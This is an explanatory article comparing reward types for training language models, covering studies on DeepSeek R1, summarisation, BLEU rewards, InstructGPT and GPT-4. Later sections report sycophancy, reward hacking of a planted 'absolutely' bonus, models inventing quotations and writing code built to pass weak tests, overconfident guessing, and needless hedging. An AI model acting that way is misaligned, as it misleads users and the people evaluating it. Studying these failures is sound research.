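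R1-Zero's lead does not prove that preference training made R1 less accurate. Dev3 was behind R1-Zero on GPQA and CNMO before any preference reward was used, and the last stage slightly narrowed both gaps. R1-Zero also had more of the training that helps with such problems. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU-hours to train it and 41,000 to train R1, and allowed R1-Zero longer answers in the last part of its training. The language rule may also have slightly reduced R1's accuracy, as it did for coding in the smaller model.

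R1 was clearly better than R1-Zero at programming. It solved 65.9% of the problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of recent contest problems, while R1-Zero solved 50.0%. Dev3 had already reached 64.6%, so nearly all of that gain came before the last stage. But R1's contest rating on Codeforces rose sharply in the last stage, from 1,746 to 2,029. That rise more likely came from the 1,300 steps with automatic checks than from the helpfulness score, because DeepSeek had seen Codeforces results fall when it trained against that score for too long.

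These scores could be inflated if the models had seen the test problems before. Kambhampati warns in Science News that a fixed set of problems cannot show whether a model reasoned out an answer or memorized it. DeepSeek removed text that overlapped with the tests from its training data, though it concedes that this would miss paraphrases. It also tested R1 on AIME 2025, which was published after the training, and R1 solved 75% of the problems. Memorization therefore can't account for much of R1's accuracy in mathematics. DeepSeek doesn't report a comparable result for R1-Zero.

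### Whose preferences R1 learned

The helpfulness reward in the last stage was based on DeepSeek-V3's choices rather than people's. People influenced R1 more through the example answers, which annotators rewrote and checked. If human judgement made R1 more pleasant to read, a good part of that effect probably came from training R1 to imitate those answers.

In training, DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of answers using the prompt format of Arena-Hard, one of R1's main tests. Under this format, the judge writes its own answer first and then compares the two candidates for helpfulness, relevance and concision. R1 therefore learned to write answers that would be preferred under the test's own instructions. The test used a different judge, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, but language models often prefer similar answers, so some of the 17-point gain on Arena-Hard may reflect this overlap. The overlap is a weaker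 explanation for the larger gain on AlpacaEval 2.

On 24 January 2025, R1 tied for first place in Chatbot Arena's human voting with OpenAI's o1 and an experimental version of Google's Gemini, after the site corrected for length and formatting. So R1's high scores from LLM judges were not just a quirk of those judges. But DeepSeek reports no human votes for Dev3 or R1-Zero, so it is unclear how much of R1's popularity came from the preference reward.

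DeepSeek did not publish the runs needed to tell which reward gives better answers. It would have had to repeat the last 400 steps with human comparisons as the reward in one run, DeepSeek-V3's choices in another, and a rule or a reference answer in a third.

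## Experiments that change only the reward

Researchers have run the kind of comparison that DeepSeek left out, but on much smaller models. The earliest experiment, on summarising news, compared a reward learned from human ratings with one based on a count of matching words.

### Matching words in summaries

The usual count is ROUGE, which has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts the words a summary shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Most versions also account for the summary's length, so a summary can't score well just by including more words.

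*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of an error that would barely lower a ROUGE score. One of the paper's summarisers wrote "Mayweather has promised to be on time for the fight", but in the article his opponent, Pacquiao, had promised this. Suppose the reference summary was "Pacquiao has promised to be on time". The false summary contains six of its seven words and five of its six word pairs. A true summary, "Pacquiao says he won't be late", contains two of the words and none of the pairs.

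At the time, ROUGE was the most common reward for training summarisers by reinforcement learning. Böhm and colleagues checked how well it tracks quality, using 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. Five crowd workers had rated each summary. The correlation between a summary's ROUGE-1 score and its average rating was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. None of the twelve automatic metrics they tried got above 0.33. Only 39% of the summaries that were good according to ROUGE-1 were also good according to the raters.

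ROUGE is better at ranking whole systems than at judging single summaries, because its errors on single summaries average out over many articles. But reinforcement learning rewards each summary separately, so those errors affect training directly.

The researchers then trained a small network to predict the ratings. They turned the ratings for each article into pairs and used the Bradley-Terry loss, as in RLHF. The network needed no reference summary, and its scores had a correlation of 0.51 with ratings it had not trained on.

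To compare ROUGE with the learned reward, the researchers took an existing summariser in which one part picks sentences from the article and another rephrases them. Reinforcement learning trains only the first part. The original reward was ROUGE, which the researchers replaced with the learned reward. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3. The summaries from the learned reward averaged 2.20 and those from ROUGE 1.75. The learned reward gave the better summary for 75% of the articles, and ROUGE for 15%. Six of the ROUGE summaries contained redundant sentences, compared with two of the summaries from the learned reward.

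This experiment changed almost nothing but the reward. The version with the learned reward also had to stop once its summary was 1.2 times as long as the reference, but the original summariser already wrote summaries of about that length. Twenty articles is a small sample, but the difference in ratings was statistically significant.

Stiennon and colleagues got better summaries when they selected them with a preference model instead of ROUGE, which supports the same conclusion. They did not train a policy on ROUGE, so this is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. The result probably carries over, because with the preference model, selection and PPO produced summaries of similar quality when the average score was the same.

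Their best-known results compare human feedback with imitation. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the Reddit posters' own 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times as large 43% of the time. In a separate rating, the larger human-feedback model's summaries got full marks for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 20% for a supervised model of the same size. The summaries improved most in how much of the post's important information they covered. Although people preferred the human-feedback models' summaries, those models scored slightly lower than the supervised ones on ROUGE.

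### Matching words with better references

A later experiment had much more success with word matching. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) used BLEU, a formula from machine translation. BLEU measures what share of an answer's words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also appear in a reference. The score is lower for answers that are too short.

They first tested BLEU on 889 chat requests from Chatbot Arena for which people had chosen between two answers. With five references written by language models, BLEU agreed with the person's choice 74.2% of the time. Two strong preference models agreed about 77% of the time, and always picking the longer answer would have agreed 65.1% of the time. The quality of the reference mattered a lot. With a single reference from a very small model, BLEU's agreement fell to 60.9%, lower than always picking the longer answer.

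Chang and colleagues then used GRPO to train each of three models twice on the same 5,000 prompts, once with BLEU as the reward and once with a preference model. The table gives the average score on four chat benchmarks, judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

| Starting model | Before training | BLEU | Preference model | Imitating the references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 40.0 |
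| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (after supervised fine-tuning) | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 33.2 |

Training with the preference model gave higher scores for both Qwen models, by 1.3 and 2.4 points, and a slightly lower score for Llama. Two of the researchers compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models without knowing which model wrote which answer. One found the BLEU model's answer at least as good 67.5% of the time, and the other 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so they don't show that people liked the BLEU answers as much overall.

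Jiang and colleagues made the same change of reward and got a worse result for BLEU. On their five tests of instructions and open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 31.6 with BLEU as the reward and 37.3 with a preference model. The 3-billion-parameter version averaged 23.8 and 28.8, respectively. At both sizes, training with BLEU did worse than training the model to imitate the references.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their different results. Chang and colleagues chose the prompts on which the untrained model's BLEU scores were lowest, after finding that BLEU worked best on such prompts. Most of their prompts involved writing, and people had written nearly half of the references in the pool they drew from. Jiang and colleagues picked prompts at random, took all their references from GPT-4o-mini and used a newer preference model. Together, the results suggest that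 word matching can work nearly as well as a preference model under favourable conditions but is much less dependable.

### One recipe, three kinds of prompt

The automatic rewards described so far all measured similarity to a reference text. Yin and colleagues used a verifier instead, and varied both the prompts and the reward.

The experiments used three sets of 5,000 prompts. The first contains competition mathematics, such as finding the probability that a random arrangement of the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 is odd. The second contains questions from many subjects, mostly science and engineering, such as how much work friction does on a heavy object dragged ten metres. The third contains chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong.

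The verifier was a simple program for mathematics and a small language model for the multi-domain questions, where a correct answer can take many forms. The preference model was Skywork-Reward-V2. Every run used PPO, and the two mathematics runs used the same problems in the same order.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and the AIME column gives the average result across the 2024, 2025 and 2026 contests.

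| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Multi-domain | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Multi-domain | Preference model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Preference model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

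On the mathematics problems, replacing the verifier with the preference model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.6 on Arena-Hard. On the multi-domain questions, the same change added 12.7 and 7.8 points.

The widest gap on AlpacaEval 2 is 31.3 points, between the chat run (61.2) and the mathematics run with a verifier (29.9). The two runs differ in both their prompts and their reward, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone. How much the reward contributes depends on the order of the changes. Replacing the verifier with the preference model on the mathematics problems adds 4.4 points, and then switching to chat prompts adds 26.9. If the prompts change to multi-domain questions first, that adds 5.2 points, the preference model then adds 12.7, and the chat prompts add another 13.4.

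How much of the gap the reward explains therefore depends on the prompts. Two correct solutions to a competition problem may differ little in ways that matter to a reader, so the preference model has little to distinguish them by. Answers to a broader question can differ in what they explain, how much detail they give and how they are organised. The trend suggests that the reward would have an even larger effect on chat requests, where training with a verifier was not possible.

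More verifiable data does not seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model, was trained with the same multi-domain verifier on 46 times as many questions as the 5,000-question run, but it scored no better, with 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2 and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

Longer answers explain only part of the preference model's advantage. On AlpacaEval 2, the median answer had 729 tokens in the chat run and about 440 in the verifier runs. But the mathematics run with the preference model had the shortest answers, at 400 tokens, and still scored higher than the mathematics run with the verifier. On Arena-Hard, after a statistical correction for length and formatting, the chat run scored 77.0 and the mathematics run with a verifier scored 62.8.

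### What the verifier taught about chat

Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the base model's Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2, although neither the prompts nor the reward involved conversation. The preference model and chat prompts together added another 15 points.

Much of that first jump probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. About a quarter of the base model's Arena-Hard answers were cut off at the 4,096-token limit, compared with about 3% after training with the verifier.

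If so, the verifier should help much less when the starting model can already answer users. Yin and colleagues repeated four of the runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained as an assistant. Training on mathematics with the verifier raised its AlpacaEval 2 score only from 20.8 to 23.3 and its Arena-Hard score from 26.0 to 27.2. Training on the same problems with the preference model raised the scores to 29.9 and 31.4, and training on chat requests with the preference model raised them to 35.1 and 45.9.

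Training only on questions with checkable answers can make a capable assistant worse. *Vero* (2026), a project on models that reason about images, reports that a model's score on captions and instructions fell from 64.8 to 26.8 after reinforcement learning without open-ended prompts. The model had started to give terse answers to everything. Adding open-ended prompts, with a language model judging the answers, raised the score to 70.6. Both the prompts and the reward changed, so we can't tell which of them was needed for the recovery.

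### Mathematics without the solutions

The preference model had no access to the solutions, but training with it improved mathematics scores nearly as much as training with the verifier. When both runs trained on the same problems, the verifier run scored one point higher on MATH500 (five of its 500 problems), 1.8 points higher on AIME, and 2.5 points higher on OlympiadBench, another set of hard problems. Both runs scored 47.8 on Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions. The largest consistent difference was in programming. On MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, the verifier runs scored 3.5 points higher after training on mathematics and 6.1 points higher after training on the multi-domain questions.

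The lead on the hardest problems may be partly luck. When Yin and colleagues repeated one configuration with a different random seed, its AIME score changed from 14.4 to 12.9, almost as much as the difference between the two rewards. The 12.7-point gap on AlpacaEval 2 is less likely to be luck, because that score changed by only 1.5 points between the two seeds.

The chat run did about as well, scoring 79.2 on MATH500, which is more surprising because only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics or statistics. The researchers found that the gains came almost entirely from fewer reasoning errors rather than from tidier final answers. They suggest that a strong preference model may recognise correct reasoning. That fits Skywork-Reward-V2's good results on the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2.

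Another explanation is that Qwen models sometimes improve at mathematics whatever the reward is. In one run, Jiang and colleagues rewarded each answer to an open-ended prompt with a random number. Qwen2.5-3B's score on a mathematics test rose from 54.0 to 59.7, almost the same as the 59.6 it reached with a real preference model. The random reward barely changed the scores for open-ended answers. Neither reward improved the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics score.

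Yin and colleagues did not train with a random reward, so some of the improvement in mathematics could have come from the training process itself. This would also explain why every run improved by about the same amount. The Llama model's results are somewhat reassuring, but the gains are small. Its MATH500 score rose from 43.6 to 46.8 with the verifier and to 47.8 with the preference model on the same problems.

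### How far the results carry

With Qwen3-8B-Base, twice the size, the pattern for open-ended answers held:

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 68.4 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 45.6 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 82.4 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | Preference model | 79.8 | 14.9 | 39.1 | 74.7 |
| Chat | Preference model | 81.0 | 15.7 | 63.6 | 85.1 |

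With the problems unchanged, the preference model raised scores by 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.7 on Arena-Hard. The verifier kept a small lead on MATH500 but lost its lead on AIME, where the chat run scored highest. This is another reason to doubt that the verifier has a real advantage on the hardest problems in runs this short. Yin and colleagues did not repeat the multi-domain run with the preference model at this size, so the 12.7-point gain was measured on only one model.

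The main open-ended scores come from a single LLM judge, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash rejudge three of the 4-billion-parameter runs. The chat run stayed well ahead, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, and the score of the mathematics run with the verifier fell from 29.9 to 8.9. The ranking of the runs is therefore more reliable than the size of the gaps between them. Gemini did not judge the runs that used the preference model on mathematics or multi-domain questions, so the two comparisons that change only the reward were not checked with a second judge.

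Training in these experiments also lasted only 60 updates and limited each answer to 3,072 tokens, and the models did not use long reasoning. The 4-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with a verifier solved only 14.3% of the AIME problems, far fewer than DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Over-optimisation could be a bigger problem in runs with thousands of updates.

The programming scores may show an early sign of this. When the preference model scored the mathematics problems, the MBPP score fell from 62.7 after the first pass through the prompts to 57.6 after the fifteenth. When the verifier scored them, the MBPP score stayed at about 61 from the fifth pass on. The fall with the preference model may be ordinary drift, because the multi-domain run with a verifier also lost three points after its fifth pass.

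The experiment only partly tests human feedback, because people and language models together curated the data used to train Skywork-Reward-V2, and no person judged the trained models' answers. All the conversations had a single turn, so the results don't cover follow-up questions or corrections.

### Using both rewards

Developers can also combine the two rewards, as DeepSeek did for R1. Yin and colleagues tested several ways of combining them on the 4-billion-parameter model.

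| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and chat mixed, preference model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mathematics and chat mixed, verifier for mathematics | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat with preference model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with preference model, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

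In the mixed runs, using the verifier for the mathematics half raised the MATH500 score by 2.4 points and lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 7.5, while Arena-Hard barely changed. The researchers also divided the preference scores by 20 in that run, to bring them closer to the verifier's scores of 0 and 1. This may have reduced the influence of the chat half, so changing the reward on the mathematics problems might not explain the whole loss on AlpacaEval 2.

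Training with the verifier on mathematics first, then on chat, gave the best mathematics scores of any 4-billion-parameter run. However, the sequential runs lasted twice as long, and no run used the same reward for both stages, so the extra training may explain the higher scores. Chat training took the base model to 61.2 on AlpacaEval 2, but the same training after the mathematics stage reached only 48.8. In the reverse order, the mathematics stage lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 61.2 to 52.2. A second stage on multi-domain questions instead lowered it only to 60.4, which suggests that the narrow range of the mathematics prompts did more harm than the verifier.

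Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 5,000 mathematics problems scored by a verifier and 5,000 open-ended prompts scored by a preference model. The trained model averaged 28.2 on open-ended tests, almost as high as a model trained on 10,000 open-ended prompts alone (28.8). It averaged 50.4 on mathematics tests, compared with 51.9 for a model trained on 10,000 mathematics problems alone. When they replaced the preference model with their own reference-based rule, the model trained on both kinds of prompt matched the mathematics-only model on mathematics and averaged 30.7 on the open-ended tests.

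*Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, by researchers based mainly at Princeton, found a sharper trade-off when starting from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that could already hold a conversation. WildBench scores answers to 1,024 real user requests from −100 to 100 by comparing them with a reference model's answers.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.0 | 26.8 | −10.6 |
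| Mathematics with verifier | 21.5 | 25.3 | −7.4 |
| Mathematics and chat, each with its own reward | 21.4 | 36.6 | 28.8 |
| Chat with preference model | 18.8 | 46.7 | 33.2 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier hardly improved chat here, as with the Llama model in Yin and colleagues' experiment. The mixed run kept nearly all of the gain in mathematics and 90% of the gain on WildBench, but only about half of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. All the runs had the same number of updates, so the mixed run had half as much chat training, and more training might have recovered some of the difference.

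Chat training alone gave about two thirds of the improvement in mathematics. In parallel runs where the model reasoned before answering, chat training raised the MATH500 score by only 0.6 points, while mathematics training raised it by 5.9. Yin and colleagues' finding that the rewards did almost equally well in mathematics may therefore not apply to models that reason at length.

Prompts also need to suit the reward. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training an assistant, uses a preference model, a version of Skywork-Reward-V2, to score open-ended quality. With one varied set of prompts, whose answers were hard for the preference model to score, the reward rose slowly while the policy got worse at science questions and at following instructions. The developers also ruled out prompts with complex constraints, because the preference model was unreliable at checking whether an answer met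 them. They chose ordinary conversation prompts and added a length penalty. So a preference model may be the wrong reward for requests that a program could check, even if it can score any answer.

### Reasoning with a preference reward

Models that reason at length before answering usually learn to do so from rewards given by verifiers, so comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary chatbot can confuse the effect of reasoning with that of the reward. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* helps to separate the two effects.

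The researchers first looked at published reasoning models of 7 or 8 billion parameters that other teams had trained on mathematics and similar subjects. These models did poorly at chat, with WildBench scores between −29.8 and 15.8. But several had learned by imitating a larger model's reasoning and had no reinforcement learning of their own. SimpleRL-Zoo, which was built on Qwen2.5-7B and is the clearest example of training with a verifier alone, scored 4.9.

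The researchers then used GRPO to train models to reason before answering everyday requests, with a preference model scoring the final answer. They also gave the same models standard RLHF, with the same prompts and preference model but no reasoning. Across six starting models, reasoning raised the average score on three chat benchmarks by 3 to 8 points. Two of the six were base models with no supervised fine-tuning. One of these, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 22.2 on WildBench with reasoning and 13.4 without it. Both scores were above SimpleRL-Zoo's 4.9.

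Long reasoning therefore doesn't make mathematics-trained models weak at conversation. Their prompts and reward are more likely causes, although SimpleRL-Zoo differs from the other two in both. The result also complicates vendors' case for RLHF, because the best models here combine a preference reward with long reasoning, which developers first trained on a large scale with verifiers.

LLM judges assigned the benchmark scores. In a blind comparison on 50 WildBench requests, people preferred the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B to the version without reasoning 31 times (62%), which could easily happen by chance if the two were equally good.

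Reasoning may also help a model exploit a faulty reward. A deliberate flaw in the reward gave a bonus to any answer containing the word "absolutely". After 70 updates, the reasoning model used the word in 96% of its answers and the other model in 19%. By update 100, both used it in more than 90%.

The choice of preference model made a larger difference than reasoning did. Standard RLHF raised Llama-3.1-8B's chat average from 7.1 to 33.1 with Skywork-Reward-V2, but only to 8.8 with ArmoRM, another widely used preference model. A developer who replaced a verifier with ArmoRM could reasonably have concluded that RLHF hardly helps. Yin and colleagues found much smaller differences among three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, but those three had learned from the same preference data.

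## Whether preference training makes answers more accurate

In short runs on mathematics problems, Yin and colleagues found that a preference model raised scores nearly as much as a verifier. Most of the evidence that vendors cite, however, is about factual accuracy. Bergmann writes that InstructGPT was better than GPT-3 at "maintaining factual accuracy", and that OpenAI's research on GPT-4 showed RLHF "doubled accuracy on adversarial questions". Both claims are based on OpenAI papers from 2022 and 2023, neither of which includes a model trained by reinforcement learning on a different reward.

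### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI used supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI trained a 6-billion-parameter preference model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI used PPO to train the language model to give answers that the preference model scored highly.

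In the best-known result, contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. These figures measure preference, which depends on more than accuracy.

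Some tasks, such as summarising a text, call for an answer that uses only the information in the prompt. On these, GPT-3 hallucinated, or made something up, in 41% of its answers and InstructGPT in 21%. *TruthfulQA* (2021) tests models with 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. InstructGPT's answers to these were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3's.

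GPT-3 is a base model, so these comparisons combine the effects of imitation and RLHF. An appendix to the paper separates the two effects. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models without worked examples in the prompt, except on TruthfulQA, where the prompt included six. The last column shows the version OpenAI calls InstructGPT, which was trained with ordinary text prediction mixed into the RLHF stage to preserve older skills.

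| Test | GPT-3 | Imitation only | RLHF | RLHF with text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful and informative | 25.1 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 68.9 |
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, questions that need counting or arithmetic | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| RTE, whether one statement follows from another | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

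RLHF nearly tripled the score on TruthfulQA, while imitation hardly raised it. This is good evidence that preference training can teach a model to avoid common falsehoods, although the size of the gain depends on the prompt. When OpenAI told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain, InstructGPT scored 31.5 and GPT-3 scored 24.2.

The gain probably owes a lot to OpenAI's instructions, which told labellers to consider truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues say the instructions favoured "epistemic humility", meaning openness about what one doesn't know. With the "no comment" instruction and no worked examples, the pure RLHF model gave truthful answers 88% of the time but truthful and informative ones only 38% of the time, so half of its answers were truthful but uninformative.

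The same caution made some answers worse. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that labellers rewarded hedging and that the preference model learned to do the same. InstructGPT also treated false premises as true. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories.

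RLHF also lowered scores on reading comprehension and translation, and mixing text prediction into the training recovered most of the loss on SQuADv2 and translation. Some of the loss may come from wording rather than mistakes. SQuADv2 and DROP measure how closely an answer's words match a reference. If the reference is "25 to 44" and a model writes "People aged 25 to 44 came second", the answer is correct but scores 0.6 out of 1. A model that has learned to answer in full sentences will lose points this way.

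### GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the RLHF model on multiple-choice exam questions. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concludes that GPT-4's ability on exams comes mainly from learning to predict text.

Bergmann's claim that accuracy doubled is harder to trace. The report gives a gain of 19 percentage points on OpenAI's own adversarial tests of factual accuracy, but this compares GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 rather than with GPT-4 before RLHF. TruthfulQA is a closer match, because its questions are adversarial and OpenAI tested GPT-4 on them before and after RLHF. GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before RLHF and much better afterwards. OpenAI had not checked whether TruthfulQA questions appeared in the post-training data, so part of this gain could be memorisation.

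The later training also worsened GPT-4's calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are correct. The base model came close to this on a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, but the finished model was clearly worse. Training on human preferences may not be the only cause, since OpenAI also rewarded GPT-4 according to written rules about when to refuse a request.

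OpenAI replaced both models long ago, but DeepSeek's scores for each training stage of R1 are more recent. The final stage, which introduced the preference reward, barely changed the results on hard science questions. Scores on obscure facts improved, but that gain may have come from the verifiers used in the same stage.

### How a convincing mistake earns a high score

A preference model learns which answers people approve of, and people can approve only of what looks right to them. Suppose a model can give three kinds of answer to a question, and its score is the share of raters who would approve. With *β* at 0.25, the formula for the best policy changes the mix like this:

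| Answer | Raters who approve | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 50% | 91.5% |
| Plainly wrong | 20% | 40% | 3.0% |
| Convincingly wrong | 70% | 10% | 5.5% |

Preference training makes the model far more accurate because raters prefer correct answers. But the share of errors that are convincing rises from a fifth to about two thirds, so the remaining errors are harder to catch. On a question the model can't answer correctly at all, training still makes more of its errors convincing, while accuracy stays at zero.

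A wrong answer can win approval through sycophancy, which means agreeing with users whether or not they are right. If someone asks for confirmation that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a rater who also believes this will probably prefer the answer that confirms it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, long or sycophantic. In one, by Sharma and colleagues (2023), a model trained to be helpful became more sycophantic. That study also found that a model could mislead people, but only after the researchers told it to.

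In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it, because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The additional human feedback had made the model worse, apparently because users' quick ratings measure something different from trained labellers' comparisons.

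### Do people approve more wrong answers after RLHF?

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at misleading people even when nobody intends it to. They used models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, a model wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test for the problem (34 on average).

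The researchers trained the question-answering model with PPO against two preference models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a preference model. In a pilot study, people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise.

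Then 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers to the questions, and 10 students with programming experience judged the programs. Neither group knew whether an answer came from before or after the training. They earned more for correct verdicts and had three minutes for each question or ten for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
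|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first case, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time. The trained models invented quotations from the story or chose misleading ones, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests.

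The conditions made mistakes easy to miss, because the stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read carefully in three minutes. The reward for the programming task was an automatic check, so that result isn't evidence against preference models. It shows that pure reinforcement learning can also mislead people if the check is weak.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found a more serious problem in the code for the question-answering task. The code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens during training. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to settle the question. The preference models received none of the story. The policy could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the preference model could not identify it, so the reward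 depended on how persuasive the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full story. They also used a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance.

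This is one of the few direct demonstrations that a general preference model can improve accuracy on questions about a text. But the starting model did no better than guessing, so it had a lot of room to improve.

Chandna and colleagues retrained the model in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so they haven't shown that people would catch the remaining mistakes. They did not retrain the programming model, but they found that the original training had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. That limit may have encouraged dense code that is harder for people to check. The original paper's first author told them that the preference models were not given the story because human judges in earlier work had not seen all of it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help.

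Wen and colleagues' figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary RLHF misleads people. They apply when the model can't produce the right answer and the preference model can't identify it. This happens in practice, for example when labellers judge medical or legal answers they don't know enough to check.

### Guessing and overconfidence under a verifier

A good verifier rejects wrong answers even when they sound convincing, but the usual reward encourages guessing. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. A model trained this way should learn to answer every question, however unsure it is.

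Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that this is one of several hidden costs of RLVR. They compared how many factual questions different models left unanswered, and how accurate the models were on the questions they all attempted. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 questions unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size, trained with reinforcement learning, left 63. Although the reasoning model answered far more questions, both models were right about 17% of the time on those that all the models attempted.

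Their own figures suggest that reinforcement learning was not the main cause. A third model of that size, trained only to imitate worked reasoning, left just 76 questions unanswered. Similarly, among the smaller models, the ordinary chat model left 1,136 questions unanswered, compared with 102 after imitation and 103 with reinforcement learning. Imitating examples that always reach an answer seems to be enough to make a model stop declining to answer.

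The results for DeepSeek's models are also mixed. R1 left only 81 questions unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3, but it was more accurate on the questions both attempted (34.6% against 27.5%) and better calibrated. R1's training used imitation and preference rewards as well as verifiers, so the improvement can't be credited to the verifiers alone.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, and gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the answers gives an error of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

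In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B's confidence while training it on mathematics with GRPO and a verifier. On AIME 2024, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its calibration error, counting only overconfidence, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

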